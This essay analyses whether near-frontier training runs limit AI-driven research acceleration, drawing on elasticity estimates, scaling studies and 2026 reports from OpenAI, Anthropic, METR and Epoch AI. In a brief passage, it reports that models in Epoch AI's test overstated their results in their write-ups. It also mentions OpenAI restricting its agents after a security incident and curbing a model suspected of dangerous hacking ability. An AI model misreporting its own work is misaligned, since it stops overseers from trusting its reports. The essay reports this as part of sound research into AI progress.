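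This also weakens an argument for preferring the version with near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue that if compute were the right input, adding training compute to the analysis should not change the estimate, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute would probably have changed the estimate a lot whichever version was right.

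An elasticity of zero does not fit the assumption either. If labour and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, a laboratory would increase both at the same rate. Staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, while the number of experiments in the data stayed constant by assumption, so experiments per employee must have fallen steeply. The analysis can still produce an elasticity near zero because its control for training compute accounts for that fall.

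Later spending accounts suggest a much higher ratio of other R&D compute to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which would mean OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute, rather than a third as much. The ratio would be about 3.4 for MiniMax and 7.1 for Z.ai. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because The Information's figure for training probably includes large runs that never led to a release. With an x of 100, OpenAI could have run about 940 near-frontier experiments by Denain and Wu's figures, instead of 33.

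A constant error of this kind would not affect the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu would have got the same estimates if the true ratio had been nine in every year. They also allow for fixed differences between companies. Their results would be wrong only if the ratio changed over time. If it fell to a quarter of its original value while wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, the estimate of 2.58 would be too high by about 0.6. Denain and Wu have figures for only one period per company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed.

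The wage data seems to be a smaller problem. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which cover about half the observations. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. But the estimates for DeepMind alone, where the wage data is best, are close to the main results.

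### Whether near-frontier experiments became scarcer

Davidson's historical argument against Josephson also applies to near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments. Yet according to Davidson, algorithmic progress has not slowed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates continue, a world that can run 1,000 near-frontier experiments will be able to run only 125 of them five years later.

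However, each laboratory does its research on its own chips. A company that goes from spending $1 million on its largest run to spending $100 million can also raise its research budget a hundredfold and afford as many near-frontier experiments as before. The worldwide number of these experiments falls because fewer companies can keep up with the spending. That loss mattered more when laboratories published most of their findings and could build on one another's experiments.

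Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Unless the extra compute all went to serving users or to RL, OpenAI could probably run more near-frontier experiments in 2025 than in 2024. Steady progress in that period would then be consistent with either view.

If Davidson is right that E shrank a little within laboratories over the whole decade, that is evidence against perfect complements, but not against a milder bottleneck. If E had halved while labour grew tenfold, research effort would have halved with an elasticity of zero. With a ρ of −0.4, it would have risen by almost half, and nobody would have noticed a slowdown caused by too few experiments. Ho and Whitfill add that the evidence for steady software progress is quite weak. A better test would compare E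 and software progress within the same laboratory from year to year, but laboratories do not publish those figures.

### Evidence from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because it remains unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. A month later, Tadepalli still relied on the 2025 study to suggest that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour.

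Cunningham and colleagues avoided estimating the elasticity by asking how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would start to accelerate without any growth in labour or compute if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had improved by about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below 15%, though they think it is rising.

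This approach can show whether a laboratory is near the threshold now, but not how long an acceleration would last. If labour and compute are complements, the gain from each extra point will shrink as experiments become scarce. A laboratory could then pass 15% and later fall back below it, even if its AI's research ability did not change.

AI labour also makes the trade-off more direct, because automated researchers and experiments now compete for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so it is hard to tell how much compute the agents took from experiments. If laboratories published this split over time, economists could see how much experimental compute laboratories are willing to give up for more labour,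 without guessing at wages.

An experiment could measure the elasticity more directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, and note that using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute have equal weights, expecting no gain from twice the researchers would imply an elasticity near zero, while expecting a 41% gain would imply an elasticity of 1. But an elasticity of 0.7 would give a 38% gain, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish that from 41%. Asking about ten or a hundred times the researchers would widen the gap, though managers have no experience of increases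 that large.

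## Scaling studies on whether small runs can replace large ones

Near-frontier experiments can limit research only if smaller ones can't replace them. Whitfill and Wu represented this with the factor x in their ratio E, but had no measurement of x. Other researchers have studied the question more directly by training models of several sizes and checking whether the small models' results predicted those of the large ones.

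Scaling studies often measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs. If an old optimizer takes 130 GPU-hours to reach a loss that a new one reaches in 100, the gain is 1.3.

Some gains are the same at every scale, so if a change gives a gain of 1.3 in a small run, it gives the same gain in a run a billion times larger, and one small test is enough. Other gains change with scale but follow a steady trend, which a few small tests of different sizes can reveal. For example, if a gain is 1.10 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.21 at 10^19 and 1.33 at 10^20, it should be about 2.6 at 10^27. A gain is unforeseeable if every affordable test is misleading about the change's effect at full scale. Only unforeseeable gains make a large run necessary as an experiment. A laboratory may need a large run to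 benefit from a predictable gain, but smaller runs can show the gain beforehand.

### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which innovations had made training more efficient. In runs of 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, they compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times as much. (A later revision of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9.)

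In the revised version, ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, excluding the part no model could remove. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute as long as both trends hold. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7, and the other innovations contribute 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360 since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress could amount to a factor of only about 20.

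Anson Ho of Epoch AI inferred that much of the measured software progress came from scaling up a handful of innovations rather than from a steady supply of new ones. To show how this can happen, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that keeps training larger models of the same modern design. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

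Ho was reluctant to rely too much on one paper. The first version, which Ho discussed, extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to estimate a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, and the relationship between gains and scale could change at larger scales. The paper also leaves out post-training and takes its estimate for better data from other studies. Ho noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

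The size of the extrapolated gain is very sensitive to the difference between the two trends. The total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if that difference were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. But a laboratory choosing between two designs mainly needs to know which one will perform better. The final experiments, which took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, were enough to show that the transformer's lead grows with scale. Its advantage was therefore predictable, at least for someone who already knew that the design was worth testing carefully at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas might hurt small models and help large ones, but they give no example.

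A predictable gain can still depend on hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to compare actual progress with progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but at fixed compute it would have doubled about every 13 months, with almost all of that slower progress coming from the switch to transformers. A software intelligence explosion would not get the extra gains from scale, even if its researchers could forecast them accurately.

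### The compute behind past discoveries

Josephson and his colleagues at XLab claimed that the largest advances need a lot of compute to discover as well as to use. In their experiments on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three techniques that help at any size (layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson put the gains from advances that depend on compute at 10- to 50-fold or more, and estimated that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

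Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the study's three largest advances all came from tiny experiments. These were the transformer, multi-query attention and the mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. The final runs in the original papers used around 10^19 FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the compute used in the frontier runs of 2025. Greenblatt equates this to an hour on one H100, though the chip would need about eight hours at 35% of its peak speed.

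Greenblatt also pointed out that the XLab experiments barely test the claim. The only compute-dependent advance they included was multi-query attention, which did not lower the small model's loss. But it is meant to save memory when a model generates text, and engineers can calculate that saving for a large model without training one. Greenblatt thinks the relevant question is whether researchers can predict a gain from small runs, which the study did not examine. He accepts that the methods labs now keep secret may be harder to predict. The three famous advances are also a biased sample, because large single improvements are the easiest to notice.

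*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced the innovation. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP. About half of the innovations used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Nine of the 36 required almost no FLOP, because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

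The compute required for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, so the share of a frontier run needed for a typical discovery roughly halved each year. If Barnett's trend continues, the median compute required for a discovery will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run.

Barnett's figures are good evidence that ideas can start in small experiments, but much weaker evidence of how much compute a laboratory uses before it includes an idea in a frontier-scale run. The original papers leave out many failed experiments, and often the later tests that confirmed an innovation in larger models. The sample also excludes whatever the leading companies have not published.

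### Forecasting a larger run

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with a thousandth of its compute, as a commenter on Josephson's post pointed out. If small runs can predict the result of a finished recipe, a laboratory can roughly estimate the model's loss without completing the large run. But this is weaker evidence that laboratories can use small runs to choose between recipes, since modest errors in two forecasts could still put similar recipes in the wrong order.

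Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied that choice for RL, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described the share of test problems a model solves as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling the recipe approaches, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. Suppose two recipes start at 20% and have a steepness of 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

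| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

A researcher who compared only the scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X, but fitting a curve to each recipe could show that Y was still improving quickly and would probably overtake it. Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real recipes and could often predict them from the early part of the curve. For their own recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the result at 100,000. With a larger model, they forecast the result at about 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

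These forecasts extrapolated to only two or three times as much compute, compared with a thousand times for GPT-4. The main test runs were also fairly large, at up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and some methods became unstable beyond about 4,000. Even the largest run would take only an hour on 100,000 GPUs, so it is hard to know how well the curves would hold for a laboratory's largest RL runs.

### When small tests mislead

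In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues mistakenly concluded from scaling experiments that, as compute increases, model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data. Developers then trained several large models on too little text. The Chinchilla study in 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* how later researchers traced the discrepancy to choices that mostly affect small models, such as whether to count certain parameters and how to tune each run.

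Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning explains much of the unreliability of small runs. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each update. They could not find a reliable trend when they tried four or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The trend became visible with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

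A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 combinations takes less than 256 GPU-hours. AI agents already did this kind of repetitive work in bulk for the NanoGPT speedrun. Better-tuned experiments could therefore make small runs more informative just as automation makes them easier to run. Lourie and colleagues used their method to show that larger models work better with normalization before each layer's main calculation than after it, a question that had taken the field years to settle. But they caution that small errors add up when researchers try to predict an exact loss, and their largest test model was tiny.

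Small experiments can reveal improvements that larger ones miss. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. Tests on artificial puzzles showed their benefit in models with under 100 million parameters. In ordinary pretraining of models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, random variation hid almost all of that benefit. When Allen-Zhu trained models with up to eight billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens, the layers helped in every comparison, and the largest model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on a knowledge test.

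Results on the puzzles had indicated that the layers would help, but not that they would save 30%. Allen-Zhu developed both the layers and the puzzles, so the result may not carry over to other people's ideas. The runs with eight billion parameters used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run. Even at that size, the results could not be used to rank the designs on simple two-step questions, because almost every model scored close to chance. It is much harder to forecast a skill that no test model has shown yet than a small improvement in loss.

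Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) found that the fastest new optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast with 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse during a run, so comparing them partway through could be misleading. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which Muon's advantage hardly depended on scale. They also treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas Forethought points to studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grew with compute. Researchers can apparently disagree about how a gain changes with scale even after testing it at several sizes.

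Some changes hurt small models but help larger ones. Developers usually filter web text to keep only the best of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on data from most of the filters than on unfiltered text, however long they trained it. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text after enough training. An agent that ran all its tests on the smallest model would reject unfiltered data, but it would see the filters' advantage disappear if it tested several sizes.

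Mohri and colleagues used the trend to predict that training on the full 240-trillion-token web collection would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. Nobody is likely to test this soon, because a run of that size would be far too expensive.

Laboratories can also use small runs to forecast how strictly to filter training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of data to keep rises steadily with compute, but at different rates for different collections. At 10^23 FLOP, the predicted share is 30% for one collection and 10% for another. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat the small runs whenever it changed its data.

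### What went wrong with GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is a useful test of forecasting because its results were disappointing even though its loss was roughly as expected. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model yet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it matched what the company would expect from ten times as much compute. But Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, notes that it improved only slightly on GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. Within about six weeks of its release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

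Small runs could predict the loss, but OpenAI could not tell from the loss whether the improvement would be worth the price, or how the model would compare with a smaller one that had more RL. It could not have learned these things from a near-frontier experiment that measured only loss, either.

*GPT 4.5*, a collection of quotations from an OpenAI video about the run, mentions several "very large de-risking runs" beforehand, so the company did not rely on small experiments alone. OpenAI had to link several clusters because the model was too big for any one of them. The engineers' status tracker initially put the training time at two years, but the estimate fell as they fixed unexpected problems.

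Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the same video, includes remarks that different parts of the project scaled in surprising ways and that some changes made during the run worked better than expected. One rare bug in PyTorch, the software used for training, caused several seemingly unrelated problems.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Such ideas make small experiments less useful, because a laboratory has to spend compute ruling them out. But the gains from many of them may shrink along a visible trend, in which case a series of medium-sized runs could eliminate them. An example of an idea that looked useless until someone tried it at full scale would be stronger evidence for the bottleneck-shift view.

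Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason with RL would have been a waste of time. RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 tries, it fails all of them 99.8% of the time and learns nothing. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, at least one of the 16 tries works 81% of the time. A test on the weaker model would therefore make RL look useless. But a laboratory needs a large run only to produce a capable model, and can then test a new RL method on that model in a short run.

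### Combining changes and producing the next model

Before a frontier-scale run, a laboratory also needs to know how its changes work together, because separate gains often overlap. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, four improvements to the transformer should have given a combined gain of 3.43 but gave only 1.33. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han found a similar overlap in an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, published in September 2026, which combined model recipes and datasets from different years in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave a gain of 12 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7, but together they gave about 15 rather than the 44 expected from multiplying the two.

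A laboratory that multiplied the gains from its separate experiments would greatly overestimate their combined effect. But both teams found the overlap in very small runs, so a laboratory does not need the full cluster to look for it. According to Patel and Han, Greenblatt also said that automated researchers could find many improvements in data simply by training on different datasets and comparing the results. That would support the compounding-loop view, since data was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's experiment. They caution that better data may matter less for larger models, and that their runs were too small to capture many gains from better recipes.

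They think model research has mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and working around limits on memory and communication. Small runs are less informative for this work because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks. But engineers can find and fix such faults during the run that produces the model, as they did with GPT-4.5, so finding them does not always require an additional large run.

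A laboratory can also test many changes at once before the run. In the earlier example, 400 near-frontier experiments were enough to check 100 ideas one at a time. The same number of experiments could check 2,000 ideas in groups of 20. If a group fails because of one harmful change, the laboratory can identify that change in about five more experiments by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates. Grouping would work less well if several changes interfered with one another, but the example shows that the number of near-frontier experiments need not grow in proportion to the number of ideas.

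No forecast can replace the finished model, which the laboratory needs for writing code, running experiments and trying new kinds of RL. Later research also takes more time or compute when the model is larger. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have needed too much time or experimental compute to further train a model the size of GPT-4.5, which helps explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

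## Measurements and interviews from inside AI laboratories

Published experiments can show how well small runs predict large ones, but only the laboratories have records of how much faster their research has become. OpenAI released two accounts of its speedup in autumn 2026, and outside evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. In older interviews, researchers guessed what would happen if AI did most of their work.

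### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Both kinds of workday last eight hours, so this is equivalent to about one agent running 24 hours a day for each member of staff. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

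The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. The November account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found growth at about this pace. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. The agents probably use fewer chips, since list prices include a margin, but the chips they use are unavailable for experiments.

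Agents also finish more of the work that researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents failed 75% of the time at writing model-serving code, which also matters for large RL runs. Agents can still be useful despite a low success rate, because engineers can test each attempt and use a single fast version for months.

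*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with forecasts drawn from benchmarks. An extrapolation for early September implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is probably a little unfair to the agents, because some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But a researcher who delegates ten two-hour tasks still gets only four or five back finished, and has to find out which ones. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

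In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Without figures for both, we can't tell how many of the extra experiments came from faster coding and how many from more compute.

A count of experiments also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a near-frontier experiment. If a laboratory that runs 1,000 small experiments and ten near-frontier ones each month doubles only the small ones, its total rises by 99%. OpenAI's record would therefore be expected under either view, and a breakdown by size would be far more informative.

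OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these measures. It says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict. It adds that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". This concession to the bottleneck-shift view is notable because OpenAI has reason to advertise its speed, but the statement refers to compute in general and does not single out large runs.

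Getting help with broken experiments is already less of a bottleneck at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for this, and attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal help channels. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs have grown a lot since then, but high-level planning is still a minimal share.

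### Whether models improved faster

OpenAI's pretraining sped up in February 2026, months before its agents began to work more hours than its people, so the speedup is weak evidence about what agents contributed.

The best evidence on capability comes from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate on a capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods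 gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the two views, and it shows that large runs have not prevented roughly a doubling of the pace. But a doubling is also consistent with the bottleneck-shift view, because even the pessimistic production functions, with ceilings of 2.8 and 5.7 times the old pace, allow it. The two views would differ more clearly about the next doubling or the one after.

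Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so it probably includes the most useful evidence about large runs. The published report does not give separate figures for the stages of training. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too.

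Other estimates start from the productivity of individual researchers. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, because research depends on compute as well as labour. If the same relationship held, quadrupling the pace would require them to be about 12 times as productive.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output with Claude Mythos Preview. By the METR note's rule, that would more than double overall progress, but Anthropic's system card for the model put the overall gain "well short of" twofold. Respondents probably overestimated, as Anthropic accepts. The poll covered only projects that people would have been doing anyway, and it did not cover how long a finished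 model takes to produce. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated estimates of their own speedup.

*My picture of the present in AI* makes a much larger deduction, estimating that engineering became 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of research labour, algorithmic progress also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress. If they account for 70%, the estimate implies that algorithms improved about 21% to 29% faster.

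### Moving compute away from Astra

According to its September account, OpenAI had to restrict some of its research in July and August 2026. On 20 July, after a security incident involving its AI agents, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused RL for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

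On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra alone, because early evidence suggested that the model might be dangerously capable at hacking. Over the next week, in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages mean that Astra-class models fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only 2%. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59 and the others gained 50. Since 50 units was a 17.2% increase, the others must have started with about 290.

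OpenAI concludes that compute will move to other uses when new controls block one. The August data supports this for RL, at least when a restriction applies to a single model. Researchers found other work for the chips within a week. When July's shutdown affected the shared service, the compute was not fully redirected, at least at first.

However, the 59.2% fall started from an unusual period, between 20 July and 6 August, when most of the Astra compute went to testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the fall may reflect the end of these tests. The data also covers only RL, so it doesn't show whether pretraining or other experiments gained or lost chips.

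GPU allocation does not measure progress. Researchers who switched to weaker models may have learned things that also applied to Astra, brought forward work planned for later, or run experiments of little value because the chips were available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the restrictions did not delay it for long, but the company has not said when the model would otherwise have been ready. Comparing what the Astra team learned per week before and after 7 August would be more useful than the GPU figures.

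### Tests with small training runs

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same test of how much Claude can speed up the training of a small AI model. Claude receives working training code and repeatedly rewrites, runs and times it, trying to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

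A run that took 52 minutes would now take one. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up small experiments, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code wasted almost all of its time. Laboratories have already spent years tuning the code for their largest runs, and AlphaEvolve's improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test also uses a fixed small model, so it does not cover the failures and communication delays of a large cluster.

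Claude can sometimes help with these failures too. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. If a similar fault stopped a frontier-scale run, such a quick fix would save days of wall-clock time, though a run that loses only 7% of its time to failures has little more to gain from faster fixes.

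Agents did even better in a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 in compute. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This supports the bottleneck-shift view, since agents found an excellent answer at small scale but testing how far it applied still required a larger model.

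Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another copy judge whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The sample, by design, contains only cases where the human choice could have been better, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. But better choices would save compute as well as labour, because each wrong turn may waste an experiment.

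Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, required models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

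The contrast with Anthropic's speed test suggests that agents do best when every attempt gets a clear score within minutes. Attempts to invent a training method also get a score, but far fewer of them succeed. In Epoch AI's test, a human had already found a better idea, so the lack of a larger run was not the main problem. For research of this kind, the slow step may still be thinking of something worth testing. Both views of large runs give little weight to this step because they concern a time when AI can supply plenty of good ideas.

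### Interviews from 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. They all expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The two most optimistic predicted that by then agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description. Two others expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit.

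Agents now do what the optimists predicted, less than halfway through the five years. The interviewees were better at judging which tasks would be easy. They rated monitoring training runs as one of the easier tasks, and OpenAI's agents now succeed at it 79% of the time. Research direction was among the tasks they considered harder, and agents still do very little of it. Owen studied individual tasks and left open how much automating them would speed up a whole project, since that could depend on compute and diminishing returns. One worry that came up was how much compute agents would need, particularly if they ran their own experiments.

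Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the overall pace of AI progress. Interviewers asked them to imagine the scenario that Davidson and Houlden later modelled, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast and so providing 900 times as much labour. The interviewees estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, so that ten years of progress would take between six months and five years. They stressed that they were very uncertain.

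The range of speedups is too wide to settle how well labour can replace compute, because the elasticities of substitution it implies cover most of the values in dispute. If labour and compute have equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour would imply an elasticity of 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup would imply about 0.93.

Most of the interviewees named the time that experiments take to run as the main obstacle, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. They expected larger gains for small experiments than for large ones, because writing the code takes up most of the time in a small experiment. For example, if an experiment takes three days to code and half a day to run, coding it 30 times as fast makes the whole job almost six times as fast. If it runs for 30 days instead, the same improvement saves less than a tenth of the time. Fixing bugs also helps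 large experiments less, since researchers usually remove the bugs in smaller runs first.

The researchers disagreed about whether better-designed experiments could make up for this. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that some experiments are much more valuable than others, so AI researchers might run many more of the best kind. A third pointed to fine-tuning, which uses little compute and is limited mostly by a shortage of people to do it. One researcher warned that some techniques, such as learning from human feedback, may fail on small models.

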